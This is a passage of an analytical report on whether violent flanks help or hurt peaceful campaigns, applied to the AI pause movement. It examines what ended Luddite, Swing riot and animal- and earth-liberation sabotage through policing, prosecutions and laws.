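The political scientist Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan found that nonviolent campaigns succeed about twice as often as violent ones. They studied sustained, organised campaigns and judged success by comparing each campaign's stated goals with policy outcomes. Their finding does not settle how a violent fringe affects a peaceful campaign.

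*Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?* (Chenoweth and Schock, 2015) examined 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006, all with far-reaching aims such as overthrowing a government. Campaigns did no better when armed groups were fighting for the same goal, and they attracted fewer participants, which indirectly lowered their chances of success. In its summary of the paper, War Prevention Initiative says that mass participation was the strongest predictor of success and that armed groups seemed to do most harm when they grew out of the peaceful campaign.

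Individual cases were more mixed. Violent groups both helped and hurt the campaigns against Ferdinand Marcos in the Philippines and against apartheid in South Africa. Chenoweth and Schock conclude that large nonviolent campaigns often succeed "despite" violent flanks, "but seldom because of them". PauseAI is not trying to bring down a government and might get a law passed without millions of protesters, so losing participants could matter less to it than to those campaigns. However, it had only hundreds of members in 2025, so it has few to lose.

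Research on the effects of riots is mixed. Dasch and colleagues cite Omar Wasow's finding that violent protests in the American civil-rights era shifted public discussion from civil rights to "social control" and moved white voters towards the Republicans. They also cite a study of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests, which found that conservatives were more supportive of the protesters' main policy goals where both peaceful and violent protests had taken place nearby.

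Benjamin Farrer and Graig Klein, whom Dasch and colleagues also cite, found that the Green Party received fewer votes where environmental sabotage had occurred nearby. This is the finding closest to sabotage of AI. However, saboteurs choose their targets, so these places may have differed from others before the sabotage.

Sabotage can also affect a movement in ways that opinion surveys and elections miss. The campaign against Huntingdon Life Sciences, then Europe's largest animal-testing laboratory, had an open wing that held protests and sit-ins and a covert one that attacked executives and property. Faunalytics' *Exploring Animal Advocacy And The 'Radical Flank Effect'* reports that the campaign drove away many of the company's business partners and lowered its share price before the authorities broke it up. The partners had reason to leave even if they disliked the protesters. According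 to Social Change Lab, the sociologist Rune Ellefsen, who has studied the campaign, and Joel Busher have shown that radical tactics can also bring more repression on a movement. The open campaigners therefore stood to benefit from the pressure the covert attacks created, but also risked being harmed by the state's response.

### Does the kind of act matter?

| Radical act | Moderate groups | Support for the cause |
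|---|---|---|
| Blockades and occupations | Small gain after the M25 protests; no gain in France | No clear effect of the M25 protests; a loss in France |
| Damage to property | Small gain in the climate experiment by Simpson and colleagues; no gain in France | No loss in that experiment; a loss in France; fewer Green votes near sabotage |
| Violence against people | Gain in the British experiment by Dasch and colleagues; none when Kane repeated it | No help from armed groups, according to Chenoweth and Schock; mixed results for riots |

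The rows overlap because researchers often describe several acts at once. The climate activists in Simpson and colleagues' experiment both damaged property and threw stones at cars, so nobody can tell which act made the moderates look better.

A 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen found that radical groups usually change support for moderates, in one direction or the other. The University of Hamburg's *How (radical) protest affects publics* reports that the review judged a negative effect more likely when the radicals use violence. The university's Hendrik Meyer suspects that whether an act crosses the audience's moral boundaries matters more than how it is formally classified. He calls the car a "sacred cow" in Germany and thinks roadblocks there by the climate group Last Generation may have offended people as much as violence would elsewhere. German newspapers also covered Last Generation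 mainly in terms of extremism and crime, while they usually linked the school strikers of Fridays for Future to their demands.

The evidence is thinnest for the acts that matter most in the dispute over AI. Reading one invented article about vandalism is very different from living through months of arson. The violence in Dasch and colleagues' stories, which includes an injured guard and burned-out cars, is also much less serious than an attempt to kill a chief executive.

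### The argument within the AI movement

Some people who want to slow AI development welcome a radical wing, even if they would not join it. They argue that a dramatic protest prepares an audience for a calmer conversation with somebody else. Another argument is that politicians have a reason to compromise with a peaceful movement, because its frustrated members may join a destructive one if they are ignored. People who make this case often point to Gandhi and King, whose movements existed alongside more violent rebels.

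King is an awkward example because he organised illegal sit-ins and marches that obstructed streets, so his success supports nonviolent law-breaking at least as well as it supports having violent rivals. The bargaining argument also assumes that moderates can offer peace in return for concessions. PauseAI cannot promise that a stranger will not throw a firebomb, so a government that wants to prevent attacks may find hiring police more useful than regulating AI.

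The 2026 attacks seem to strengthen Anton Leicht's earlier worry about association. Rogers, who is much more sympathetic to protest, agrees that violence can leave a whole movement "tarnished". OpenAI's Chris Lehane spoke of "doomers" after the firebombing, a word that covers PauseAI's members as well as anyone who might attack an executive. Simpson and colleagues warn that a positive flank effect could shrink or reverse if opponents persuade the public that moderates and radicals belong together. The accused man's posts on PauseAI's forum make it easier for opponents to link the two, although PauseAI says he had no role in the group.

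For the contrast to help moderates, the public must also know that there are two groups. About 87 per cent of British adults said they had heard of Just Stop Oil even before the motorway protests, and half supported Friends of the Earth. Social Change Lab thinks the effect may work best in large movements like the climate movement, where people can easily tell the factions apart. Its article for Waging Nonviolence, *Where is the AI safety movement?*, describes a few scattered protests over AI but no mass movement. Voters who have never heard of PauseAI cannot compare it favourably with an arsonist, and may first learn of it from a news report about the arson.

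If the public does learn to tell the groups apart, PauseAI's best strategy is probably to keep condemning violence. Simpson and colleagues' results also suggest that Stop AI's blockades might make PauseAI's call for a halt look slightly more moderate, but that Stop AI's demand for a permanent ban will not.

### Did the attacks of April 2026 change anything?

Transformer cites an Ada Lovelace Institute survey in which 72 per cent of Britons said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 per cent in 2023. Support for regulation was therefore already growing before the attacks, so a further rise afterwards would not show that the attacks had helped.

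The other possible measures have similar problems. PauseAI's membership count dates from seven months before the firebombing, so it cannot show whether people joined or left afterwards. Donors' fear of being associated with violence may have added to PauseAI's shortage of money, but small campaign groups often run short without any scandal. Legislators who restricted data centres in 2026 were under pressure from residents worried about water and electricity. Altman and Dario Amodei endorsed slowing down in September, five months after the attack, but they were also responding to developments in AI.

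An experiment could isolate part of the effect by showing some people a report of the firebombing and then asking everyone about PauseAI. It would need about 800 people in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.14 standard deviations. Measuring the effect of a real attack is harder because pollsters get no notice of it. Social Change Lab could survey people just before the motorway blockade because it knew when the protesters would start.

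## What ended the machine-breaking of the 1810s and 1830s?

Troops, executions and concessions from employers helped end England's two best-known waves of machine-breaking, and economic recovery probably helped prevent more. The Luddites, textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816, stopped in the Midlands after winning better pay and in Yorkshire after meeting armed resistance. The army and the courts defeated the Swing rioters, farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines between 1830 and 1832, but the riots seem to have kept many of the machines from coming back.

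### Three Luddite campaigns

The Luddites took their name from Ned Ludd, an apprentice who, according to legend, smashed two knitting frames in 1779. The government treated them as one movement, but *The machine breakers* (Hobsbawm, 1952) argues that they were several, most of them independent of one another.

Framework knitters in the Midlands began the attacks in March 1811. They made stockings and lace in their own cottages, mostly on frames rented from their employers, and they objected to low pay and to "wide" frames that produced cheap, inferior goods. Macmillan's *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking* adds that Luddites wanted minimum wages and a ban on flooding the trade with workers who had not served an apprenticeship.

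The Yorkshire Luddites were croppers, highly skilled men who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth. Early in 1812 they began attacking the shearing frames and gig mills that were replacing them. In Lancashire, weavers attacked mills that used steam-powered looms, when food was so expensive that people were also rioting over its price. When a crowd attacked Burton's Mill at Middleton in April 1812, the defenders opened fire and killed several people.

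### Bargaining by riot

Hobsbawm called the Midlands attacks "collective bargaining by riot". The knitters were scattered across many villages and had no strike fund, so an employer could easily find someone to work during a strike. Nobody could work on a broken frame, and breaking it also cost the employer money, since he usually owned it. The knitters broke old frames as well as new ones because they wanted better terms and did not object to the machinery itself.

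This method had often worked in the previous century. Miners in Northumberland burned pit-head machinery in the 1740s and won a sizeable wage rise. When weavers in the west of England rioted in 1726–7, the government told their employers not to antagonise them, and Parliament approved a collective agreement that gave them most of what they wanted. By the 1790s governments had become much less willing to compromise.

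Workers who opposed new machines could be selective. In 1778–80, rioters in Lancashire destroyed large spinning jennies, which were suitable only for factories, but spared those with 24 spindles or fewer. They were therefore not anti-technology extremists in Lubrano's sense.

### Petitioners and machine-breakers

The same trades had a moderate wing, which appealed to Parliament. Weavers asked for a legal minimum wage, and the House of Commons refused in 1808. Croppers asked for the enforcement of old laws restricting the new machinery, and Parliament repealed those laws in 1809. An Act of 1799 had already banned trade unions and collective bargaining. Closed political channels explain the split in these trades much better than the split in the AI movement, which they explain only partly. Few of these men could vote, and Parliament had rejected their petitions before most of the attacks began.

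In the Midlands, the radicals seem to have given way to the moderates for a time. Frame-breaking there died down in February 1812, and the knitters turned to a campaign, led by Gravener Henson of Nottingham, for a law to regulate their trade. The historian E. P. Thompson thought the change was so sudden that former Luddites were probably helping to run the campaign. He attributed the lull to the fact that most employers had agreed to pay more, several thousand troops had arrived, and Parliament was considering the death penalty for frame-breaking. The House of Lords rejected Henson's bill that summer. Some knitters later resumed frame-breaking, but never on the scale of the first winter.

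### Troops, spies and the gallows

The government eventually deployed 12,000 troops against the Luddites, more than Wellington took to fight Napoleon's armies in Portugal in 1808. A large force was not much use without information. Luddite Bicentenary (2012) transcribes a letter of 29 February 1812 in which Joseph Radcliffe, a Yorkshire magistrate, describes cavalry arriving from several towns and special constables taking their oaths. Radcliffe still could not find the offenders, who fired guns every night to mislead the searchers, and he asked for the power to search for arms.

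Many neighbours protected the Luddites. According to Hobsbawm, nobody in Nottinghamshire denounced them, though many small employers must have known who had broken their frames. Magistrates around Bolton paid spies, but a local critic later accused the spies of encouraging the burning of Westhoughton Mill in April 1812.

Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime in March 1812. The maximum penalty had been 14 years' transportation to a penal colony, but the earlier provisions had proved "ineffectual", according to the new law's preamble, reproduced in The Statutes Project's *The Frame Breaking Act*. One MP, Mr Hutchinson, doubted that the death penalty would stop the attacks either, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. Another speaker wanted to give local people a reason to prevent the damage by making knitters liable for the value of the frames they rented and charging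 the county of Nottingham for the losses, as Hansard's *Frame Work Bill* records.

The Act probably achieved little. The Midlands had become calmer before it passed, and the worst violence in the north came the following month. The Act covered only the frames used to make stockings and lace, so it could hardly have deterred croppers or weavers. Judges seem never to have passed a death sentence under it, because they preferred older laws.

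In Yorkshire, armed defence had a clearer effect. In April 1812 a large party of Luddites attacked William Cartwright's mill at Rawfolds. Soldiers and armed workmen were waiting there, and they drove the attackers off and fatally wounded two. The Luddites never made a comparable attack on a Yorkshire mill again. But about two weeks later, four men ambushed and killed another mill owner, William Horsfall. Defending the mills may have shifted some of the violence from machines to people.

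One of the four, Benjamin Walker, turned informer. In January 1813 the government put more than 60 men on trial at York for crimes it linked to the Luddites, though many of the men had no connection with them. The courts acquitted 30. The authorities hanged the three men Walker had betrayed, and hanged or transported others for other offences. The attacks on mills had stopped nine months before these trials, so although the trials are often credited with ending Luddism in Yorkshire, they more plausibly deterred people from starting again.

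### Trade and bread

Lord Byron blamed the unrest on 18 years of war. In a speech recorded in Hansard, he told the House of Lords that the new frames would not have harmed workers while trade was good, but that manufactured goods were now "rotting in warehouses" because nobody could export them. If he was right, the Luddites should have stopped when trade recovered and food became cheaper.

Economic recovery came too late to explain why the attacks stopped, though it may help to explain why so few followed. Bread prices were still rising when the knitters paused in February 1812 and when the croppers stopped attacking mills that spring. In June the government lifted its restrictions on neutral shipping, which had badly damaged trade with the United States, but the Americans had just declared war, so that market stayed largely closed. Wheat prices did not fall steeply until 1813 and 1814.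 Luddites destroyed lace machines at Loughborough in 1816, after peace had brought a new depression.

### The Swing riots

The farm labourers of southern and eastern England had a simpler complaint, which was that machines were taking their threshing work. Threshing, which separates grain from its husks, had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-powered one about ten times. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began to destroy the machines, and the unrest spread to 45 counties. Threatening letters were signed "Captain Swing", an invented name. By the end of the year, rioters had attacked 514 threshing machines. They also burned barns and demanded higher pay.

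Many people who were supposed to resist the machine-breakers did not. Hobsbawm quotes a magistrates' clerk in Wiltshire who reported that farmers were leaving their machines out for the crowd to destroy. Some magistrates advised farmers to stop using the machines, until the Home Secretary, Lord Melbourne, reminded the magistrates that the law protected machines like any other property. A farmer who had bought a machine only to keep up with his neighbours might not have minded if everyone's machines were destroyed.

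After a slow start, the government sent in the army and set up a special commission, which passed 252 death sentences. The authorities commuted most of the sentences and transported hundreds of labourers to Australia. Meanwhile, many farmers agreed to pay a minimum wage. *Rage Against the Machines* (Voth and Caprettini, 2017), an early version of the main economic study of the riots, credits the revival of demand for labour in spring 1831 with doing much to reduce the protests.

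Soldiers and wage rises explain the first decline in the riots better than the return of farm work in spring, because the riots had peaked in November 1830, when work was still scarce. Farm work picked up every spring, and threshing would normally have put labourers in competition with machines again the following winter. Unrest continued at a lower level for more than a year, but rioting on the scale of the first winter did not return. By then many of the machines and many of the men who had led the crowds were gone.

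### Did machines cause the riots?

In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested the link between threshing machines and the unrest. They searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers for advertisements mentioning the machines, added examples from agricultural surveys, and compared the results with records of riots in 9,674 parishes. Riots occurred in 26.1 per cent of parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6 per cent of those without one.

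This difference could be misleading if farmers avoided buying machines where they already expected trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type to predict where farmers would buy machines. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers preferred not to grow wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with more clay had fewer machines and fewer riots, although they had been no calmer before 1830. They estimated that each extra recorded machine led to about 6.5 more riots.

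That figure is almost certainly too high for a single real machine. The researchers found advertisements for threshing machines in only 36 of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked such machines, or about one in nine. If they missed other machines at a similar rate, each machine they recorded represents about nine real ones, and the effect of each real machine would be closer to 0.7 riots. The method also assumes that soil affected riots only through the machines. Wheat-growing parishes may have had more harvest workers who were idle in winter, which could have caused unrest even without machines. But in the earlier version of the study, the result would lose statistical significance only if such direct effects accounted for about three quarters of the link between soil and riots.

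The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in parishes closer to manufacturing towns, where displaced labourers could more easily find other work. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed common land, on which labourers used to keep animals. These comparisons are less reliable than the main result, because the soil method does not work well in the smaller groups, but they support the idea that another source of income makes people less likely to riot.

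### Did the machines come back?

Hobsbawm thought the Swing riots might have been the most effective machine-breaking of all. The labourers soon lost their wage rises, but the threshing machines "did not return on anything like the old scale". He admitted that nobody could tell how much of this was due to the rioters and how much to farmers who had never liked the machines.

In the 2019 revision of their working paper, Caprettini and Voth report that between 1832 and 1853, parishes at an average distance from an attack on a threshing machine adopted 42 per cent more threshing and mowing machines than parishes where attacks had occurred. The attacked parishes also had about a quarter fewer inventors in the decade after the riots. *Rage against the machines*, a poster about the same research, reports the opposite pattern for seed drills and other machines that did not save labour. This suggests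 that farmers were avoiding the kind of machine that had provoked riots, and had not simply become too poor to buy equipment.

These results do not appear in the published article. The researchers again counted machines mainly through advertisements, so they would have missed any farmer who kept his machine but stopped advertising it after seeing his neighbour's barn burn. Even if the slowdown was real, it was local. The rioters may have given some labourers another decade or two of winter work, which would have been valuable to them, but threshing machines eventually became standard on English farms.

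### Lessons for governments that do not hang protesters

Governments in Europe and the United States no longer execute people for breaking machines, but this may matter less than it seems. In Yorkshire, a defended mill and an informer did more visible damage to the Luddites than the law that made machine-breaking a capital crime. Criminologists generally find that the likelihood of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. Modern police can also guard buildings and recruit informers, though Horsfall's murder suggests that attackers may then target people instead, which is easier and worse.

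Identifying attackers also depends on whether the people around them sympathise. Nottinghamshire's knitters lived among neighbours who shared their grievances and kept quiet. Sam Kirchner's colleagues in Stop AI, by contrast, called the police when they feared that he might become violent. A resident who attacks a data centre might find more people willing to protect him, because local opposition to a project can be nearly unanimous.

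Concessions worked best when the demand was specific and an employer could meet it. Residents who want a data centre moved, or an illustrator who wants payment for her work, have demands similar to the knitters', but no company could grant a worldwide halt to AI development or the collapse of industrial society.

Giving way under threat also teaches both sides that violence works, as it did in the eighteenth century. In 1829 a colliery manager told the House of Lords that cutting miners' wages on the Tyne and Wear would risk the destruction of the mines. Parliament could have avoided teaching this lesson by letting workers bargain lawfully, but in 1812 it rejected the knitters' bill and kept the ban on unions. A modern government can respond to lawful campaigners before anyone attacks, so that its concessions do not reward violence.

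On an LSE blog, Caprettini and Voth concluded from the Swing riots that modern societies should consider welfare and alternative employment for displaced workers instead of slowing the adoption of technology. Their findings support this advice for people who lose their jobs to AI, but apply little to the arsonists at Meudon or people who fear extinction, since neither group's complaint is about income.

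## What stopped the arson and intimidation of the animal and earth liberation campaigns?

Prosecutions probably did more than anything else to stop the intimidation of animal-testing companies in the 2000s. Prosecutions came too late to explain the decline in environmental arson in the United States, which began after 2001, four years before the FBI made its main arrests. The best-known American law against animal-rights attacks came even later, after attacks by both movements had fallen by about four fifths.

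### Four groups

In 1976, the Animal Liberation Front (ALF) broke away from Britain's Hunt Saboteurs Association, whose members disrupted fox hunts. ALF activists took animals from laboratories and farms and damaged the property of people they accused of exploiting animals. In *Terrorist and Non-Terrorist Criminal Attacks by Radical Environmental and Animal Rights Groups* (2012), the criminologists Carson, LaFree and Dugan quote the group's aim as ending the "property status" of animals.

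Dave Foreman and others founded Earth First! in the United States in 1980. Its members blockaded logging roads and committed sabotage. Some put metal spikes in trees to make logging dangerous. In May 1987 a spike severely injured George Alexander, a sawmill worker in Cloverdale, California. Judi Bari, who became one of the group's leaders, later renounced tree-spiking and tried to win loggers over. Foreman left in 1990, complaining that the group had turned to left-wing politics.

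British members of Earth First! disagreed about whether to break the law. In 1992, those who wanted to continue with sabotage founded the Earth Liberation Front (ELF), which left Earth First! free to protest openly. Stop AI's founders split from PauseAI over a similar question, although they wanted to block doors rather than commit arson. In the United States, people using the ELF's name set fire to car dealerships, research offices and houses under construction.

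Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC) began in Britain in the late 1990s, after a television documentary showed staff at Huntingdon Life Sciences mistreating animals. The laboratory could protect itself with fences and guards, so SHAC's supporters concentrated on its bankers, insurers and suppliers, who could end the pressure by dropping one customer. Supporters held lawful protests, but some also sent death threats, damaged cars and harassed employees at home. Stephens Incorporated, an American firm and one of Huntingdon's main financial backers, sold its shares after such a campaign.

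### Leaderless cells and a rule against harming life

The ALF and the ELF had no membership lists or headquarters. Anyone who followed their published guidelines could carry out an attack and claim it in the group's name. Police therefore had no leadership to arrest or infiltrate. Good Authority, a political science site, says the movement is best understood as an idea. The ADL's *Ecoterrorism*, a report written for law enforcement, says that most attacks remained unsolved. SHAC was more vulnerable because it had public organisers who ran a website and spoke to the press.

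The guidelines told activists to take all necessary precautions against harming any animal, human or otherwise. In the United States they mostly succeeded. Carson, LaFree and Dugan compiled a database of 1,069 crimes by radical environmentalists and animal-rights activists between 1970 and 2007. Only ten of the crimes injured anyone, and nine of those injured just one person. The only person killed was Hyram Kitchen, a veterinary dean in Tennessee, who was shot in February 1990. Animal-rights groups had threatened a month earlier to kill one dean a month for a year, but nobody claimed responsibility for his death and investigators never established who killed him.

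British activists came closer to killing people. In 1990 a car bomb aimed at a researcher in Bristol injured a baby in a passing pushchair, and in 2001 attackers with pickaxe handles beat Huntingdon's managing director outside his home. A leaderless group cannot expel people who break its published rule against violence.

Financial damage was far more common. The American database gives a figure for only 23 per cent of the incidents that caused damage, and those figures alone total more than $194 million. About a quarter of that comes from one ELF fire at an unfinished block of flats in San Diego.

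American incidents peaked at 159 in 2001, then fell by 79 per cent by 2007. But attacks aimed at particular people, ranging from slogans on a house to bomb threats, kept rising until 2005, when they made up almost half of all incidents, compared with 8.6 per cent in 1997. Animal-rights activists were about five times as likely as environmentalists to target a person. Attackers may have turned to people because property was well guarded, as some Luddites may have done in Yorkshire, but the shift also matches SHAC's deliberate strategy of targeting people.

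The largest single source for the database behind these counts was a chronology kept by the Foundation for Biomedical Research, which had lobbied for tougher laws against the activists. Carson and colleagues could confirm only 56 per cent of the non-terrorist incidents in news sources they considered unbiased. They also probably missed many minor acts of vandalism, so the finding that deaths and serious injuries were rare is more reliable than the exact totals.

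### Operation Backfire

In 2004 the FBI merged seven investigations into arson and sabotage in the American West under the name Operation Backfire. Its main target was a cell known as the Family, which had carried out attacks for both the ALF and the ELF. Deshpande and Ernst (2012), in *Countering Ecoterrorism in the United States*, put the damage the cell caused at more than $40 million. The cell's best-known fire destroyed a ski lodge at Vail, Colorado, in 1998.

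Investigators made their breakthrough when they persuaded Jacob Ferguson, a member of the Family, to help them. He visited old friends around the country and secretly recorded them talking about the fires. In December 2005 and January 2006 prosecutors charged 13 people, several of whom then gave evidence against the others. A leaderless movement is hard to infiltrate from outside, but each cell is vulnerable to informers because it relies on a few friends keeping quiet for life.

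START's *Law Enforcement Efforts to Counter Violent Extremism* (2012), a summary of case studies by a research consortium at the University of Maryland, credits the informant and unusually close cooperation between local, state and federal agencies. It says the arrests were associated with a significant reduction in the group's activity, or an end to it. But it dates the Family's 20 attacks to between 1995 and 2001. If those dates are right, the group had been inactive for about four years before the arrests, so the arrests cannot explain why it stopped. START warns against drawing general conclusions from the case.

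One person quoted in Pacific Standard's *Whatever Happened to ‘Eco-Terrorism’?* guessed that a core of "just a few members" had set the more serious fires, "and once they went to jail, that was it". A START study of the years 1995 to 2010 gives some support to the first half of this theory, finding that 59 offenders were responsible for 147 offences. However, researchers can count only identified offenders, and most attacks were never solved. Another START report, *An Overview of Bombing and Arson Attacks* (2013), attributes 239 arsons and bombings to the two groups over the same years. Even if all 20 of the Family's attacks were among them, they would make up only 8 per cent. The San Diego fire, the most expensive of all, came in 2003, after the Family had stopped.

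The arrests may have had more effect on people outside the Family. *The Criminal Conduct of Radical Environmental and Animal Rights Groups* (Carson 2010), a dissertation based on an earlier version of the same database, recorded about 45 purely animal-rights incidents in 2005 and 13 in 2006. The timing fits both the arrests and the trial of SHAC's American organisers, six of whom a New Jersey jury convicted in March 2006. Both cases showed activists that they could be prosecuted, and we can't tell from annual totals which mattered more.

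### Long sentences

American judges can lengthen a sentence for arson if the arsonist was trying to influence or retaliate against the government. Under the federal guidelines, this "terrorism enhancement" raises the seriousness of the offence by 12 levels and puts even a first offender in the worst category for criminal record. A judge applied it to some of the Family in 2007. The ten members she sentenced received between about three and 13 years.

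One early severe sentence seems to have deterred nobody in the short run. In June 2001 an Oregon judge sentenced Jeffrey Luers to more than 22 years, later reduced to ten, for crimes that included burning three vehicles at a car dealership. While he awaited trial, members of the Family had burned about 35 more at the same dealership and mentioned his prosecution in their statement. This was a small example of backlash, because the prosecution gave them a grievance and a target.

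Carson's interviews suggest that ordinary activists think about punishment. She spoke to 25 people in a large north-eastern city, most of them young and educated. Several said they would not risk arrest because a criminal record could keep them out of medical school or a job. They feared getting caught at all, so a short sentence might have deterred them as well as a long one. Most also thought violence was wrong or would discredit the cause. But these were lobbyists and demonstrators, and the eight with criminal records had mostly committed minor offences such as trespass. People who had already decided to burn a building might have reasoned differently.

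### Did American laws lower the risk of attacks?

The Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act became law on 27 November 2006. It extended the Animal Enterprise Protection Act of 1992, which already covered people who disrupted laboratories and farms. The new Act protected a wider range of victims and set new penalties (Lewis & Clark Law School, 2023). Prosecutors could use it against someone who threatened a supplier's employees, as well as someone who attacked the laboratory.

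Carson (2014), in *Counterterrorism and Radical Eco-Groups*, tested whether this Act and three earlier ones had deterred attacks. She used a series hazard model, which examines the gaps between one incident and the next. The hazard is the chance that the next attack happens at a given moment, if it hasn't happened already. If a law deters attacks, the hazard should fall and the gaps should lengthen. Comparing monthly totals would miss some of this, because five attacks on one day count the same as five spread over a month.

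The results in *Counterterrorism and Radical Eco-Groups* differed from law to law:

| Law | Change in the hazard of another attack |
|---|---|
| Tree-spiking clause of the Anti-Drug Abuse Act, 1988 | Down 11% overall and 15% for environmental attacks; up for terrorist, damaging and animal-rights attacks |
| Animal Enterprise Protection Act, 1992 | No significant effect |
| Anti-Terrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act, 1996 | No significant effect |
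| Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act, 2006 | Down 47% overall, 42% for damaging attacks and 52% for animal-rights attacks |

A 47 per cent fall in the hazard is large. If the hazard were otherwise constant, such a fall would lengthen the average wait for the next attack by 89 per cent (1/0.53 ≈ 1.89). The fall was also greatest for animal-rights attacks, the ones the Act was meant to prevent.

The annual totals cast doubt on whether the Act caused the decline. In Carson's dissertation, total incidents fell from 159 in 2001 to 28 in 2006, and the Act was in force for only the last five weeks of 2006. In 2007 there were 29 incidents, and purely animal-rights incidents rose to 17 from 13 the year before. The dissertation's version of the hazard model adjusted for a long upward trend and for how closely recent attacks had followed one another, but not for the previous year's arrests and trials.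 Its estimate of the Act's effect may therefore include a decline that earlier prosecutions had helped to cause. The estimate also rested on only about 31 incidents, because the data stopped at the end of 2007. In August 2008, after Carson's data ended, someone firebombed the home of one researcher at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and the car of another.

The dissertation's results also depend heavily on the method. When Carson analysed the number of incidents per month or quarter, the 2006 Act had no significant effect, and the 1992 Act was associated with more attacks, including a 13 per cent rise in damaging incidents per quarter. In the hazard model, the 1992 Act seemed to cut the hazard of terrorist attacks by 60 per cent. She and her colleagues later reclassified the incidents, reducing the share they counted as terrorism from 59 to 17 per cent, and the effect was absent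 from her 2014 article. These results are too unstable to support a claim of either deterrence or backlash.

The 1988 clause seems to have been least effective against tree-spiking, the crime it named. Of the 31 tree-spikings in the dissertation's data, 28 happened after the clause became law. The rise in the hazard of animal-rights attacks could mean some activists switched targets, as Carson suggests, but it could equally reflect the growth of the animal-rights movement at the time.

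Carson, Dugan and Yang (2019), in *A Comprehensive Application of Rational Choice Theory*, compared the timing of incidents with a record of federal government actions that covered much more than legislation. One of their methods was a Granger test, which checks whether adding past government actions to past attacks improves predictions of later attacks. They found that incidents declined when the government strengthened the deterrents to committing them. A Granger test can't rule out a third factor that influences both, but this result agrees with the evidence from 2006 that enforcement mattered, whatever the effect of any one law.

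Tough measures do not always reduce political violence. LaFree, Dugan and Korte studied six British attempts to stop republican violence in Northern Ireland. According to a summary by the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, three seemed to increase the risk of attacks, two made no difference, and only a surge of more than 30,000 troops seemed to reduce it. The IRA had a community of supporters that troops and mass detentions could anger. ALF and ELF cells had no comparable community, which may be why there was little sign of a general backlash.

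### How Britain protected Huntingdon

The British government first had to keep the Huntingdon laboratory in business. By 2001 no commercial bank would give the company an account, so the Bank of England gave it one, and the government later helped it to get insurance. Company directors gained the right to keep their home addresses off the public register. Huntingdon moved its headquarters to New Jersey in 2002, and its new American parent company made it easier for shareholders to stay anonymous.

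Financial protection from the state reduced what the activists could gain. SHAC could frighten away a bank, but it could not close Huntingdon's laboratory that way if the state stepped in. The protection kept Huntingdon in business but did not stop the intimidation, which continued for several years against suppliers who had no such help.

From 2003 the High Court granted Huntingdon and other targets injunctions under a law against harassment, which banned or strictly limited protests in zones around laboratories and employees' homes. Breaking an injunction was a crime, so police could arrest protesters at the scene without first proving a conspiracy. In 2004 police chiefs set up the National Extremism Tactical Co-ordination Unit, which advised companies and helped local forces recognise when seemingly isolated incidents were part of a national campaign.

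In 2005 Parliament made it a crime to commit or threaten certain unlawful acts to make a supplier break its contract with an animal research organisation, and a separate crime to intimidate anyone connected with one. The maximum sentence was five years. The offences dealt directly with SHAC's method, since the law now treated a threat to a caterer or courier as part of an attack on the laboratory.

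On 1 May 2007 about 700 police officers raided addresses in Britain, the Netherlands and Belgium and arrested more than 30 people. In January 2009 a judge jailed seven of SHAC's organisers for between four and 11 years. The prosecution relied mainly on conspiracy to blackmail, an old offence with a maximum sentence of 14 years. SHAC's leaders were not imprisoned under the new offences of 2005, just as no Luddites were hanged under the 1812 law against frame-breaking. SHAC's American organisers were also imprisoned under an older law, the 1992 Act, before Congress passed its tougher replacement.

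Protests at employees' homes fell steeply in 2005 and 2006, according to the British pharmaceutical industry's figures. The injunctions, the police unit and the new offences probably contributed, but they came so close together that nobody can separate their effects. The mass arrests came after this decline and seem to have mattered more in preventing a recovery, because SHAC never regained its strength and closed in 2014 with Huntingdon still in business.

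Some of the violence moved abroad, where British injunctions and police could do little to protect targets. In the summer of 2009, arsonists burned the Austrian holiday home of Daniel Vasella, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, after somebody had stolen his mother's ashes from a Swiss cemetery. Activists accused Novartis of being a Huntingdon customer.

### Ageing activists, new tactics and partial victories

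Police action explains the decline of SHAC better than it explains the decline of environmental arson. Animal-rights incidents in the United States stayed near their peak until 2005, so most of the fall in total incidents before then must have come from environmental attacks. That fall began before Operation Backfire's arrests, so something else started it.

According to an EBSCO encyclopedia entry, experts largely attribute the decline to the greater attention paid to terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Arsonists then faced a larger FBI effort and a public less willing to tolerate explosions. But a few of the older activists Carson interviewed remembered the attacks and said that 9/11 had not changed their own decisions.

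Activists also grew older. When the FBI arrested Daniel McGowan, a member of the Family, in December 2005, he was working in New York for a group that gave legal information to victims of domestic violence. He and others had become disillusioned with arson after two fires in May 2001, one of which destroyed a university building in Seattle. Several members had found jobs, partners or other causes by the time Ferguson visited them with a hidden microphone. People can live in secrecy and fear for only so long, and a cell that recruits only trusted friends has few people to replace members who leave.

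*On the Radical Cusp*, a study of 84 American attacks between 1998 and 2005, found some evidence that political violence has a general life cycle, and little evidence that militant movements keep becoming more radical. If such campaigns usually die down on their own, governments will often introduce a new measure near the peak and then take credit for a decline that was already coming. Carson's model assumes a long upward trend, so it could not easily detect this.

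Other tactics also became more attractive. Animal-rights groups won publicity and changes in company policy with undercover films of farms, and Wayne Hsiung's group began to remove animals openly. Climate change gave environmentalists a larger cause that suited mass protest. These alternatives may have drawn some people away from sabotage, but they grew most after the attacks had declined.

Partial victories might have satisfied other activists. The federal government sharply reduced logging in the old forests of the Pacific Northwest in 1994, but most of the Family's fires came afterwards. Britain banned fur farming in 2000. Cambridge University abandoned plans for a primate laboratory in 2004, partly because of the cost of protecting it, and in 2005 a Staffordshire family agreed to stop breeding guinea pigs for research after activists stole a relative's body from her grave. The Cambridge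 and Staffordshire successes could just as easily have encouraged more intimidation. SHAC's campaign collapsed without a comparable victory, since Huntingdon was still testing on animals.

### The "Green Scare"

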